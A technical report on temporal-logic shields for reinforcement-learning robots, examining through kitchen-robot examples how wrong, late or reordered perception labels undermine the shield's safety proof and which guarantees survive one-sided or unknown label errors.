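# What a temporal-logic shield guarantees when perception-derived labels can be wrong

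## What is a temporal-logic shield, and what does its proof assume?

A temporal-logic shield is software that sits between a robot's policy (the program that chooses its actions) and its motors. It checks each proposed action against a rule written in formal logic and blocks or replaces any action that could lead to a breach. Roderick Bloem and colleagues proposed the idea in *Shield Synthesis* (2015) for reactive systems, which are circuits and programs that respond step by step to a stream of inputs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied it to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward.

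A policy learned through reinforcement learning comes with no guarantee of safe behaviour, in training or afterwards. Designers can attach penalties to unsafe actions, but Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that even a fully trained policy may still choose one. A shield's proof concerns only the shield and holds whatever the policy proposes, so nothing has to be proved about the neural network. But the proof assumes, among other things, that the shield receives correct labels, such as "a person is within reach". On a physical robot, a learned detector supplies those labels and sometimes gets them wrong.

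### Labels, traces and temporal operators

Designers build rules from atomic propositions, which are yes-or-no facts about the world. The tutorial *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) defines a labelling function as a map from each state to the set of propositions that hold in it, called the state's label. If time advances in discrete steps, a run of the robot produces a sequence of labels σ₀, σ₁, σ₂ and so on, called the run's trace. Some propositions concern only the robot, while others depend on things it does not control. One of the tutorial's examples is that the robot keeps a safe distance from a human, which can become false because either of them moved.

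Linear temporal logic, or LTL, takes the ordinary connectives "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→) and adds operators about time. Three are enough here:

- X φ ("next") holds at step i if φ holds at step i + 1.
- G φ ("always", from "globally") holds at step i if φ holds at i and at every later step.
- φ U ψ ("until") holds at step i if ψ holds at some step j ≥ i and φ holds at every step from i up to, but not including, j.

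The formula φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") requires ψ to come true at some point. With U, "stay out of this area until the knife is down" would also require the robot to put the knife down eventually. The weaker formula φ W ψ drops this requirement. It abbreviates (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ, which means that φ holds either until ψ comes true or forever.

U requires its second condition to hold eventually. This matters because the shields of Alshiekh and colleagues enforce only safety properties. A property is a safety property if every trace that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. Examples are "the tank never falls below one litre" and "once open, the valve stays open for at least three seconds". Könighofer and colleagues contrast these with liveness properties, such as "the drone eventually reaches its destination". No finite stretch of behaviour proves a violation of that property,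 because the drone might still arrive. The requirement in U is also a liveness requirement. A robot that carries a knife around forever would violate it, but no finite part of the robot's behaviour would prove the violation.

Any violation of a safety property can be recognized from a finite prefix of the trace, so a finite-state machine can detect it. Standard algorithms translate an LTL safety formula into such a machine, called a safety automaton. It reads the trace one label at a time and updates its state with a fixed transition function. Some states are designated safe, and the trace satisfies the formula exactly when the automaton never leaves them.

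### Two rules for a kitchen robot

Take a mobile robot with one arm that works in a kitchen alongside people. Its designers want it to keep two rules.

Rule 1: whenever a person is within reach, the arm is still at the next step.

G (near → X still)

Under Rule 2, after picking up a knife, the robot does not enter the handover area (the counter where it passes things to people) until it has put the knife down.

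G (pick → X (¬handover W put))

Here *near* means that a person is within the arm's reach, *still* means that the arm is not moving, *pick* means that the gripper has just closed on a knife, *put* means that it has just released one, and *handover* means that the robot is in the handover area. The formula for Rule 2 is slightly stricter than the English because it forbids being in the area, not only entering it, so a robot that picks up a knife there has one step to leave.

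The propositions also come from different sources. *Still* comes from the joint encoders, which measure the arm's own motion and are seldom wrong. *Near* needs a system that detects people, and *pick* needs one that can tell a knife from a spatula.

Rule 2's automaton has three states: not carrying, carrying, and violated. It starts in not carrying and stays there until a label contains *pick*, which moves it to carrying. From carrying, a label with *put* returns it to not carrying, a label with *handover* but not *put* moves it to violated, and any other label leaves it in carrying. It never leaves violated. The automaton state is the shield's memory of the past events that still matter for the rule. *Pick* is true for only one step, but the transition it triggers changes what the robot may do for as long as the knife stays in the gripper. The shield may therefore permit different actions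 for two identical camera images, depending on what happened earlier.

Rule 1 needs less memory. Its automaton has the states free, stop due and violated. A label with *near* leads from free to stop due. From stop due, a label without *still* leads to violated, a label with *still* but not *near* leads back to free, and a label with both keeps the automaton in stop due.

### Computing the shield as a game

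A rule alone does not determine which actions are risky. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which must brake long before the edge, when nothing has yet gone wrong. To plan ahead, the shield needs a model of how the world may respond to actions. They call this model an abstraction. It is a second automaton that reads pairs of a label and an action, and the only requirement is that no run of the real environment ever drives it into its error state. The abstraction can therefore be crude, allowing many things that never happen, as long as it allows everything that does.

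Suppose that in the abstraction the kitchen arm has three speeds (stopped, slow and fast), each action holds the speed or changes it by one level, and a person can come within reach at any step.

The construction then takes the product of the rule's automaton and the abstraction. Each position in the product pairs a state of the automaton with a state of the abstraction, for example "arm slow, free". Two imaginary players, the environment and the robot, play a safety game on these positions. At each step the environment picks the next label and the robot picks an action, and the two choices determine the next position. The robot loses if the automaton reaches its error state while the environment has kept within the abstraction. If the environment breaks the abstraction first, the robot wins by definition, since the shield only has to work in environments that conform to the abstraction.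 The environment is treated as an opponent only to cover the worst case.

The winning region is the set of positions from which the robot player can avoid losing forever, whatever the other player does. An algorithm finds it by working backwards. It starts with the positions that already breach the rule, adds every position from which the environment can force play into the set, and repeats until nothing new turns up. Könighofer and colleagues note that the time this takes grows only linearly with the size of the game graph. (In their version the agent moves first and the environment answers, but the idea is the same.)

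Under Rule 1, any position with a stop due and the arm moving is lost. The position "arm fast, free" is also lost, because the environment player can pick *near* and the arm can then brake only to slow, so it is still moving at the next step, when a stop is due. The position "arm slow, free" is safe because the arm can brake to a stop in time, and both positions with the arm stopped are safe too. A further round of the algorithm finds no more lost positions. The shield will therefore never let this arm go fast, even though going fast breaks no rule by itself.

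A designer who finds that too restrictive can refine the abstraction. If nobody can come within reach without first spending a step in an approach zone around the robot, the designer can add this to the model. The shield can then allow fast motion while the zone is empty, because the arm has time to brake twice before anyone could come within reach. This adds one more proposition that the robot's perception has to get right, "the approach zone is empty".

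Alshiekh and colleagues work through a larger example, a 100-litre water tank. When the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out per second. The valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds at a time, and the tank must neither overflow nor run dry. The product game has 602 positions, most of them winning. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds at full inflow with no outflow would add six litres, and it forces the valve open when the level gets too low.

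Once the winning region W is known, the shield is simple. Let g be its current position, l the label it receives and δ the game's transition function. The allowed actions are

allowed(g, l) = { a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W },

the actions that keep play inside the winning region. After the robot acts, the shield moves to the position that l and the executed action determine, and waits for the next label.

A shield can be placed before or after the policy. A preemptive shield gives the policy a list of allowed actions before it chooses. A post-posed shield checks the policy's chosen action and replaces it with an allowed one if it is forbidden. The policy may also submit a ranking of several actions, in which case the shield takes the highest-ranked one that is allowed. The 2017 text covers both placements, while the version that Alshiekh and colleagues published at the AAAI conference in 2018 covers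 only the post-posed shield. Könighofer and colleagues note that preemptive shields are easy to add to learning algorithms that accept a list of forbidden actions, while post-posed shields are easy to add to almost anything, though overriding a policy during training can slow its exploration. The choice of placement doesn't affect safety, since both rely on the same winning region and the same labels.

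### The theorem and its premises

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that every trace the environment, shield and policy can produce together satisfies the rule. They also prove that the shield always leaves at least one action available, so the robot never gets stuck.

The proof is by induction on the steps of the run. The shield starts at a winning position. From any winning position, whatever label comes next, at least one action leads to another winning position, and the shield permits only such actions, so the run never leaves the winning region. The rule's automaton inside the shield tracks the trace. At winning positions, it can reach its error state only after the abstraction has reached its own, meaning the environment has done something the model excludes. Until then, the run cannot breach the rule.

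A companion result, minimal interference, limits how much the shield may forbid. The shield disables an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction and with everything observed so far, taking the action would carry a non-zero probability of a later breach no matter how the policy behaved afterwards. The shield has no information that rules out that environment, so it has to forbid the action. The interference is minimal only relative to the abstraction, as the slow kitchen arm shows.

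Spelled out, the safety theorem rests on four premises:

1. The run starts inside the winning region.
2. The abstraction is sound, so the real environment never does anything it excludes.
3. The labels are correct, so at every step the shield receives the label that truly holds.
4. The motors execute the action that the shield lets through.

The paper states only part of what the proof assumes as an explicit assumption. Its Assumption 1 requires that a Markov decision process can describe the environment (a model in which the current state and action fix the probabilities of the next state), that someone has constructed an abstraction, and that the learner can take the shield's state as an input. The last requirement is there to help learning converge and doesn't affect safety. The other premises appear in the definitions and the proof. The proof assumes that every reachable position is a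 winning one, which is false if the initial position is not. In the interaction loop, the environment executes the shield's action. The shield's input is f(s), where f is the labelling function and s is the actual state of the world.

Some premises are harder to satisfy than others. Starting inside the winning region depends mostly on procedure. This premise can fail if someone switches the shield on while the arm is moving fast, or restarts the robot with a knife already in the gripper, so that Rule 2's automaton starts in the "not carrying" state when the robot is carrying the knife. If a robot ends up outside the region, Könighofer and colleagues recommend a predefined fallback such as braking. If no safe action exists to begin with, no shield exists, and the designers have to lower their requirements.

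The literature discusses the soundness of the abstraction more openly than the proof's other premises. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) calls an environment compatible if it conforms to the shield's assumptions, and offers no safety guarantee for other environments. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends shields to some liveness rules, and its guarantee has the same condition. The construction includes this condition by counting a broken abstraction as a win for the robot. If a cook reaches in through a serving hatch that the approach-zone model left out, the theorem doesn't cover what happens next.

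The premise about motors can largely become part of the premise about the abstraction. Könighofer and colleagues do this for a drone in the wind, where the environment player may push the drone north-east when it chooses north. If designers know that the kitchen arm's brakes sometimes take two steps, they can include that in the model, and the shield will then limit the arm to lower speeds.

The abstraction could also allow for odd sequences of reported labels, but the rule's automaton would still take those reports as input, so any guarantee about the world would still depend on the labels being correct. The theorem would establish only that the reported trace satisfies the rule, which does not protect a person whom the detector missed. Könighofer and colleagues note that a shield can keep the robot out of every state marked as a collision but cannot ensure that a vision system classifies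 an object correctly.

Most of the early experiments never tested the assumption that labels are correct, because they ran in simulators. In one by Alshiekh and colleagues, a policy learned to play the Atari submarine game *Seaquest* from screen images alone, while the shield that kept it from running out of oxygen or surfacing too early took its inputs directly from the simulator's state. The car in the conference version of their paper has eight sensors that trigger whenever a wall is less than 60 pixels away, so its labels have no errors. The tool in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates the shield's model from the simulated environment with a single call, so the model and labels come from the same code that runs the simulation. These results are good evidence that the algorithm does what the theorem says, but they don't show how a shield performs on a robot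 that has to detect for itself whether a person is near.

Labels can also be correct but late. The classical deterministic construction does not handle delayed observations, so Cano Córdoba's doctoral thesis from Graz, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), extends it. Wrong labels are harder to handle, since a late label was at least true at some earlier moment. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) notes that the standard model of a labelled environment assumes a perfect labelling function, and replaces that function with one that returns a probability for each proposition. Shields for partially observable environments offer other possible approaches. The rest of this report examines what fails when labels are wrong and how much of the theorem a designer can recover.

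## How does one wrong label void the proof?

Let lᵢ be the true label at step i, which Alshiekh and colleagues write as f(sᵢ), and let rᵢ be the label that the robot's perception system reports. The safety theorem covers only runs in which rᵢ = lᵢ at every step. Finding the effect of one wrong label requires repeating the induction with lᵢ and rᵢ as separate variables.

### Where the proof uses the true label

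The induction starts at a winning position g₀, and this step involves no label. Every winning position offers a safe action even when labels are wrong, because this is a property of the game, which the designers solved before the robot moved. So the half of the theorem about never getting stuck still holds when the detector is wrong.

The true label matters once the shield has to act. In the proof, the shield takes aᵢ from allowed(gᵢ, lᵢ) and moves to δ(gᵢ, lᵢ, aᵢ). On a physical robot it does both with the report:

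aᵢ ∈ allowed(gᵢ, rᵢ) and gᵢ₊₁ = δ(gᵢ, rᵢ, aᵢ).

A wrong label may lead the shield to allow an action that the true label would have ruled out. It may also cause the shield to record the wrong position, which the shield then uses to compute the allowed actions at every later step.

The induction still works, because gᵢ₊₁ is still a winning position. But the proof also needs the shield's automaton to be in the state that the true trace would have brought it to. This is true by construction if the shield reads f(sᵢ). It stops being true at the first step where rᵢ and lᵢ lead to different states.

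The final step of the proof relies on the soundness of the abstraction, which covers the labels that f assigns to states the environment actually visits, but not the sequences of labels that perception reports.

The proof now covers only the reported trace. It guarantees that the sequence (r₀, a₀), (r₁, a₁), … satisfies the rule for as long as it stays within the abstraction, but this guarantee can be worthless. Suppose someone tapes over the kitchen robot's camera, so that it never reports a person. The reported trace then contains no *near*, so Rule 1 holds on it trivially, and the arm may keep moving even when someone is standing next to it. A log built from the same reports would show no violations.

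A wrong label does not always lead to a breach. If the arm is stopped and the policy leaves it stopped, failing to detect a person changes nothing. The rule's automaton determines how much harm a wrong label can cause and for how long.

### Three wrong labels in the kitchen

The first example uses Rule 1 (whenever a person is within reach, the arm is still at the next step) and the simple abstraction in which a person can come within reach at any time. The arm is moving slowly when, at step 10, someone comes within reach and the detector misses them. With the correct label, the shield would allow only braking, but with the wrong one it also allows the arm to hold its speed. If the policy holds speed, the arm is moving at step 11, which breaks the rule. At step 11 the detector reports the person correctly, so the shield allows only braking, and the arm is still at step 12.

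If the detector misses the person for n steps in a row, that person stands next to a moving arm, in breach of the rule, for at most n steps. After that the error has no effect, because the state of Rule 1's automaton depends only on the latest label. The breach at step 11 still makes the formula false for the whole true trace, because "always" allows no exceptions. But the designers can start a fresh copy of the rule at step 12, when the shield's position is again both correct and winning, and the induction holds from there.

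Rule 2 behaves differently. The robot picks up a knife, and the detector labels it a spatula at the moment the gripper closes. Every other label in the run is correct.

| Step | Event | True label | Reported label | Automaton on the true trace | Automaton in the shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gripper closes on a knife | *pick* | (none) | carrying | not carrying |
| 2 | Robot drives off | (none) | (none) | carrying | not carrying |
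| 3 | Robot enters the handover area | *handover* | *handover* | violated | not carrying |
| 4 | Robot releases the knife there | *put*, *handover* | *put*, *handover* | violated | not carrying |

The shield never blocks anything because its automaton never enters the carrying state. Correct labels at steps 2 and 3 don't help, since *pick* is true for only one step and no later label repeats the information. This holds however long the carry lasts. The reported trace contains no *pick*, so Rule 2 never applies and the trace satisfies it throughout.

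In the third case, the detector correctly reports that the robot has picked up the knife. While the robot is carrying it, a bowl hides the blade from the gripper camera, and the detector wrongly reports *put*. The shield's automaton returns to "not carrying", and from then on the shield lets the robot into the handover area with the knife in its gripper.

The wrong label here is a false alarm. Whether a false alarm or a miss is harmless depends on the part the proposition plays in the rule. A false *near* only stops the arm unnecessarily, but a false *put* cancels an obligation, so it is as dangerous as a missed *pick*.

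*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the same mechanism outside shielding. A reward machine is an automaton that reads labels and gives reward when the right events have happened in the right order. In the paper's running example, a mining robot has to dig up gold and bring it to a depot, but it can't reliably tell gold from iron pyrite. It gives one pyrite cell a 60 per cent chance of holding gold. If it treats anything it considers at least 50 per cent likely as true, digging in that cell moves its reward machine to "has gold", and the robot sets off for the depot with pyrite. Li and colleagues call this way of tracking the state "naive" and point out that one error carries over into all later predictions, because each predicted state is computed from the one before.

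### Which automata recover by themselves

A simple test is to start two copies of the automaton in different states other than "violated", feed both the same labels, and check whether they must end up in the same state.

Two copies of Rule 1's automaton that start in different states reach the same state after reading one identical label. More generally, if an automaton's state depends only on the last k labels, then k correct labels in a row remove the effect of any earlier error. Such an automaton is called definite.

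Two copies of Rule 2's automaton remain in different states until a label with *pick* or *put* arrives, which can take arbitrarily long. After the misread knife, they reach the same state only at *put*, when the carry ends and the protection is no longer needed.

In some automata, correct labels never undo the effect of an earlier wrong one. Suppose the kitchen has a single pause button that switches the arm between enabled and disabled, and the rule is that a disabled arm doesn't move. If the button reader misses one press, the shield's automaton is in the opposite state from the true one. Every later press, read correctly, switches both, so they stay opposite until a second misreading cancels the first.

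States with no way out have a related problem, because a small chance of error at each step adds up over a long run. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, agents keep a probability for each state of a reward machine while carrying out a task, which is to fetch coffee and take it to an office. With noise on all the relevant sensors, agents that used the correct, hand-written machine did worse than agents that used a machine learned from noisy data. The paper's explanation is that the correct machine let probability leak at every step straight into its final state, which could end episodes too early, while the learned machine slowed the leak. So a machine that captures the task exactly does not necessarily work best with unreliable labels.

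A designer can sometimes choose an automaton that recovers faster. If the perception system can report *holding* (a knife is in the gripper now) at every step, then G (holding → X ¬handover) is nearly equivalent to Rule 2 and needs only one step of memory. A single misreading of the knife then affects the shield for only one step. However, the shield now depends on the detector during the whole carry, not only at the start and end. If the detector mistakes this particular knife for a spatula from every angle, it will be wrong at every step and the rewritten rule will give no protection.

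### Reports that the abstraction rules out

Each wrong label so far could have been true. A flickering detector can also produce a sequence of labels that the abstraction excludes.

In the refined abstraction, nobody can come within reach without first spending a step in the approach zone. A person has walked in through the zone and is standing beside the robot. The detector reports them at step 20, reports nobody anywhere at step 21, and reports them again at step 22. The abstraction correctly excludes this sequence, because people don't vanish for one step and then reappear next to a robot.

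At step 21 the detector simply misses the person, and the arm may start to move. Step 22 is worse, although its label is correct. It places a person within reach directly after an empty zone, so the shield's copy of the abstraction goes to its error state. Alshiekh and colleagues count a broken abstraction as a win for the robot, and in their water-tank example they merge all such positions into a single "paradise state". Every action is then winning, so allowed(g, l) contains every action. The shield keeps running but blocks nothing from step 22 on, even though the detector has found the person again.

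This failure is hard to notice because the shield is still formally inside its winning region. Alshiekh and colleagues treat reaching a state outside that region as proof that the abstraction is incorrect. Here the abstraction was correct and the label was wrong, but the labels alone don't show which of them is at fault.

Other constructions have no paradise state, so a flicker can lead to a situation that the strategy doesn't cover. *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (Meng and Kress-Gazit, 2024) uses specifications in GR(1), a fragment of temporal logic in which a rule has the form "if the environment keeps to these assumptions, the robot keeps to these guarantees". Once an assumption fails, the rule no longer requires anything of the robot. The paper's strategies are finite-state machines with a partial transition function, so an input that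 the assumptions exclude may have no next state. The theorem still holds whether the program then allows every action, allows none and leaves the robot stuck, or brakes because that fallback was built in.

The robot's true state can also leave the winning region while the shield's recorded state stays inside it. If the detector misses a person in the approach zone, the arm may be moving fast when that person comes within reach. The true state is then already outside the winning region, so a correct label comes too late.

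Roboticists have studied broken assumptions, mostly in cases where the environment really did violate them. In the main example of Meng and Kress-Gazit, a robot must go from an assembly area to a loading area without sharing a region with an obstacle, which the user has assumed to be static. The obstacle then moves into the aisle on the robot's route. A monitor compares each observed change with the assumptions and relaxes the one that failed. If the task has become impossible, the program searches for a new skill that makes it possible again, here a route through the walkway. But the monitor relies on the same perception as the rest of the system, so a flickering label would make the obstacle appear to jump, and the program would relax a true assumption. This is cautious, since the robot then plans for an environment that can do more, but enough relaxations could leave it with no way to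 do its task.

*INPROVF* (2025), which uses language models to repair robot controllers after such violations, lists earlier methods that are better suited to flicker. One keeps the safety constraints in force during a temporary violation. Another tolerates violations that last at most a fixed number of steps and are separated by violation-free stretches. Either could keep a shield working after step 22, but the detector would still have missed the person at step 21.

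An assumption about how people move lets the robot do more, but a wrong report can contradict it. Under the simple abstraction, the arm stays slow, but no flicker of *near* can switch the shield off.

### Labels that arrive late

A label that arrives k steps late may be wrong for k steps. The delay acts as a missed detection of length k when a person comes within reach, and as a false alarm of length k when they leave. But delay is much less harmful than detection error, because if all labels arrive in order and equally late, the reported trace is the true trace shifted by k steps, and the shield's automaton is exactly k steps behind the true one. If the detector reports a knife late, the automaton still enters the carrying state, so Rule 2 is at risk only if the robot can reach the handover area within k steps of picking up the knife.

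This regularity makes a full guarantee possible. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) presents the construction that Cano Córdoba later included in his thesis. The shield receives the state as it was δ steps ago, where δ is the longest possible delay, and stores the actions the robot has taken since. These determine the set of states the system could be in now, and the shield allows an action only if it is safe in all of them. In one example, a car that detects a pedestrian has to plan for every position the pedestrian could have reached during the delay.

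Computing such a shield is harder. In the worst case the computation grows exponentially with the delay δ, so the algorithm solves the game for a delay of one step and discards the losing states before moving on to two steps. In the driving simulator CARLA, with steps of half a second, computing a shield against collisions with another car at a crossing took 13 seconds for a delay of one step and 167 seconds for three. The shielded car avoided a collision in every situation tested, braking earlier as the delay grew. In a scenario with pedestrians, the game occasionally reached states for which the strategy had no action, according to the paper because the continuous world was rounded to a grid. The car broke no safety rule in that scenario either, but the theorem's guarantee did not cover those states.

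The extra caution lowers performance. In a grid world where a robot collects treasures while a child chases it, increasing the delay from zero to three steps cut the average score from 42.5 to 26.8 and raised the number of shield interventions from about 91 to about 122 per 2,000-step run.

Under the simple abstraction, a one-step delay means that a person could be within the kitchen arm's reach at any time without the shield having a report of it, so the arm is safe only if it never moves. With the approach zone in the model, the arm can move again, but only slowly, one speed level below what it could reach without the delay. A report that the zone was empty one step ago means that nobody is within reach now, but someone may be at the next step.

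Delay is easier to handle than error, so it can help to convert errors into delay. Suppose the robot takes a majority vote over the last three reports of *near*, and the detector is never wrong more than once in any three steps. Then one-step flickers disappear, and a person who stays for at least three steps registers at most two steps late, which a delay-resilient shield can allow for. This does not work for Rule 2, because *pick* is true for only a single step, so the vote would delete every true pick-up along with the false ones.

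The guarantee also depends on labels arriving in order. Cano Córdoba and colleagues assume a first-in, first-out channel, which a robot with separate detectors may not have. Suppose the robot puts down one knife at step 10 and picks up another at step 12. If the *pick* detector is immediate but the *put* detector lags by three steps, the shield receives *pick* at step 12 and *put* at step 13. From then on, its automaton stays in "not carrying" for the rest of the second carry. Both labels were true when the events happened, but the effect is the same as that of the misread knife.

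### What label noise does to trained agents

*Assessing the Robustness of Intelligence-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (Nodari and Cerutti, 2023) measured how often agents trained with perfect labels completed their task when given bad ones. The agents followed reward machines and had no shield or safety rule, so the experiment did not measure safety breaches. It is relevant to shields because reward machines and shields both depend on an automaton that reads labels.

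Nodari and Cerutti tested agents in two small grid worlds, each with three rooms and a hallway, where an agent could see only the room it was in. In CookieWorld, the agent presses a button, which makes a cookie appear in one of two rooms, and then has to find the cookie and eat it. In SymbolWorld, a symbol and sometimes an arrow in the first room tell the agent which symbol to go to and in which room, and touching the wrong one ends the episode. They trained ten agents for each world without noise, using correct, hand-written reward machines, and every agent succeeded in every test episode. They then added noise by having the program, with a set probability at each step, replace one randomly chosen element of the label with a random one or, in some cases, remove it. Each agent played 1,000 episodes of at most 500 steps.

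| Labels altered | CookieWorld success | SymbolWorld success |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 98.28% | 99.91% |
| 10% | 84.24% | 99.30% |
| 30% | 61.35% | 96.58% |
| 50% | 45.18% | 92.87% |

Most wrong labels did no harm, because an error can cause a failure only when it affects a label that the automaton is waiting for. A successful CookieWorld episode takes about 36 steps, so at 1 per cent noise roughly 30 per cent of episodes contain an altered label, yet fewer than 2 per cent failed.

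SymbolWorld agents seldom failed, but when they did, they walked to the wrong symbol after about as many steps as a successful agent needed, whereas failed CookieWorld agents ran out of time. Nodari and Cerutti trace the SymbolWorld failures to the step when the agent first reads its instructions. If noise changes the symbol in that one label, the reward machine moves to the state for a different task, and the agent fails even if every later label is correct. This is the same kind of error as taking a knife for a spatula. It was rare because random noise seldom hits that step, but Nodari and Cerutti note that an attacker who could choose when to corrupt a label would not depend on chance.

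The percentages don't carry over to shields. The noise was independent from one step to the next and affected all labels equally, while a real detector tends to repeat its errors and get some labels wrong more often than others. Wrong labels about an agent's task also tend to make it fail, whereas wrong labels about a shield's rule lead to a breach only if the policy then tries something forbidden.

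*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* shows that training with the noise present does not solve the problem by itself. One of the methods it compares learns its reward machine as if labels were perfect and takes the current state directly from the sensor output. In the office tasks, this method did well with perfect sensors but much worse when the accuracy of the sensor for the first required event dropped to 90 or 80 per cent. On the hardest of these tasks, visiting four places in order, it did not converge under noise. The method that allowed for noise did much better. With 80 per cent accuracy on all sensors, its agents still did well on sequences of three places, but they did slightly worse on four and much worse on five.

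## Which guarantees stay absolute when labels can be wrong?

The safety theorem of Alshiekh and colleagues is absolute, meaning it holds on every run that meets its premises. A designer who drops the premise that every label is correct has to replace it with a weaker limit on the errors, and how weak that limit can be depends on both the rule and the detector. Research on noisy monitoring shows which guarantees remain when the errors have no limit.

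### If any label can turn into any other

Runtime verification checks a system while it runs. A program called a monitor reads the trace and decides whether it satisfies a temporal-logic property. A shield does much the same when it updates its rule's automaton, and it also blocks actions. Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, study monitors that receive a damaged trace. Engineers already meet the problem in space and in the air. Messages from the Mars Science Laboratory sometimes arrive out of order, and lost telemetry from unmanned aircraft can cause spurious readings. The paper models the damage as four kinds of change to a finite trace:

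- Stutter repeats a label.
- Loss deletes a label.
- Reordering swaps two neighbouring labels.
- Corruption replaces a label with any other label.

A detector that misclassifies what it sees corrupts the trace.

The monitor's verdict on what it has read so far is "true" if every continuation satisfies the property, "false" if no continuation does, and "?" otherwise. A property is immune to a kind of change if the change never alters the verdict. Kauffman, Havelund and Fischmeister show in *What Can We Monitor Over Unreliable Channels?* that a property immune to one such change is immune to any number of them, so testing a single change is enough.

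Stutter, in which the channel repeats a label, does the least harm. The operators G, U and W don't count steps, so stutter can't change whether a trace satisfies a formula without X. It can matter for Rule 1 (whenever a person is within reach, the arm is stationary at the next step), which contains X. Suppose a person comes within reach of a moving arm and the arm stops by the next step, as required. If the channel repeats the label that contains the person, the received trace shows the arm moving one step after the person arrived, which violates the rule. Rule 2 (no entering the handover area with a knife) also contains X, but stutter breaks it only when the robot picks up a knife inside the handover area, where it has exactly one step to leave.

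Reordering labels doesn't affect a property whose verdict depends only on which labels occur and how often. "Nobody ever comes within reach" is an example. Neither kitchen rule qualifies, because both depend on the order of the labels.

No useful guarantee stays absolute when labels can be lost or corrupted. Loss can delete labels one at a time until the trace is empty, so a property immune to loss has the same verdict on every trace as on the empty one. For corruption, Ferguson and colleagues prove that repeated replacements can turn any trace into any other trace of the same length, so an immune property must have the same verdict on all traces of a given length. If that verdict is "true", every possible trace satisfies the property, and if it is "false", none can. The remaining properties are those for which the monitor outputs "?" forever, such as "the robot returns to its charger again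 and again".

Even when a property is not immune, some of its verdicts may be trustworthy, meaning that the monitor would have reached the same verdict on the undamaged trace. Under loss, a "false" verdict on "nobody ever comes within reach" is trustworthy because deleting labels cannot make a person appear, so an engineer reading the log can believe the alarm. A shield, however, lets the arm move when there is no alarm. Under loss, the absence of an alarm doesn't show that nobody is within reach, since the missing label may be the one with the person in it. Under corruption, no "true" or "false" verdict is trustworthy unless the property is trivial. A chain of replacements can turn any trace into any other of the same length, so a trustworthy verdict would have to be the same for all of them.

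If the *near* label can be wrong in arbitrary ways, a robot can still keep Rule 1 by never moving its arm. Any guarantee that lets the arm move has to assume that some label errors don't occur.

### Errors in one direction only

As the false *near* and the false *put* showed, whether an error is harmless depends on the rule. A designer can therefore recover the whole theorem for detectors that err only in the harmless direction.

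A proposition is a trigger for a rule if making it true at more steps can never turn a violation of the rule into compliance. It is a release if making it false at more steps can never do so. Triggers switch restrictions on, and releases lift them. In the rule's formula, a trigger has an odd number of negations applied to it and a release has an even number, counting the left side of an "if … then" as one more negation. This works because ∧, ∨, X, G, U and W are monotone, meaning that making one of their operands true at more steps can never turn the result from true to false.

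The one-sided-error lemma is as follows. Suppose the run starts in the winning region, the abstraction allows the reported trace, and the motors execute the actions the shield lets through. If perception also never misses a trigger, never falsely reports a release, and labels every other proposition correctly, then the true trace satisfies the rule.

The proof starts from the reported trace, which satisfies the rule by the shield's usual induction. Deleting the falsely reported triggers and adding the releases that perception missed turns it into the true trace. Neither change can cause a violation, because reversing it, by adding a trigger or removing a release, can never repair one. The true trace therefore satisfies the rule too.

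In Rule 1, G (near → X still), *near* is on the left of the arrow and is a trigger. The theorem holds however often the detector reports people who are not there, as long as it never misses a person within reach. A designer can make misses less likely by lowering the confidence at which the detector reports a person, or by enlarging the zone that counts as within reach, but neither step proves that no misses remain. A detector that always reports a person satisfies the lemma, but the arm then never moves.

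In Rule 2, G (pick → X (¬handover W put)), *pick* and *handover* are triggers, so the shield may treat a spatula as a knife, and the designer may draw the handover area too large on the map. *Put* is a release, so perception may miss it but must never report it falsely. The robot with the hidden blade broke this condition. If the detector misses a *put*, the shield stays in its "carrying" state, and a robot with an empty gripper may be unable to approach the counter until it has picked up and released another knife. A designer can avoid most of these errors by taking *put* from the joint encoders instead of the camera. Once the gripper has opened fully, it no longer holds a knife, unless the knife has stuck to it.

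The premise about the abstraction still matters. If the model includes the approach zone, a phantom person who appears next to the robot without crossing the zone contradicts the abstraction and switches the shield off, as the flickering detector did. If the zone detector also never misses anyone, the shield can discard the phantom report, because a real person would have been detected in the zone first.

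For some propositions, false positives and false negatives can both do harm. Each press of the arm's pause button can either start or end a restriction, so a missed press and a falsely detected press are equally dangerous. The same conflict arises when one rule uses a proposition as a trigger and another uses it as a release. For example, if a further rule lets the robot turn on the hob only while a person is near, a false *near* could let it do so with nobody there. Here the designer can give the shield two reports of *near* from the same detector, one with a low confidence threshold for Rule 1 and one with a high threshold for the hob rule.

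### Labels that can be "unknown"

Between those two thresholds lies a range in which the detector commits itself to neither answer. Ferrando and Malvone (2024), in *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information*, build monitors that handle this case explicitly. Standard monitors treat a proposition missing from the label as false, although it may only be unobserved. Ferrando and Malvone replace each proposition with two, "known to be true" and "known to be false". When the monitor lacks the information, the label contains neither. They then rewrite the formula so that it refers to these new propositions. For Rule 1 the result is

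G (near is known to be false ∨ X (still is known to be true)).

A shield built for the rewritten rule would stop the arm unless it could confirm that nobody was near, in line with the one-sided lemma.

Their case study is a simulated rover that inspects barrels of nuclear waste. The monitor sometimes cannot distinguish a cut in a barrel from a rust stain, or one type of radiation from another. If a barrel has a cut and no rust, the monitor gets no information about either. In the kitchen, a camera that cannot distinguish knives from spatulas would leave *pick* unknown whenever the gripper closed on either, and a cautious shield would keep both out of the handover area.

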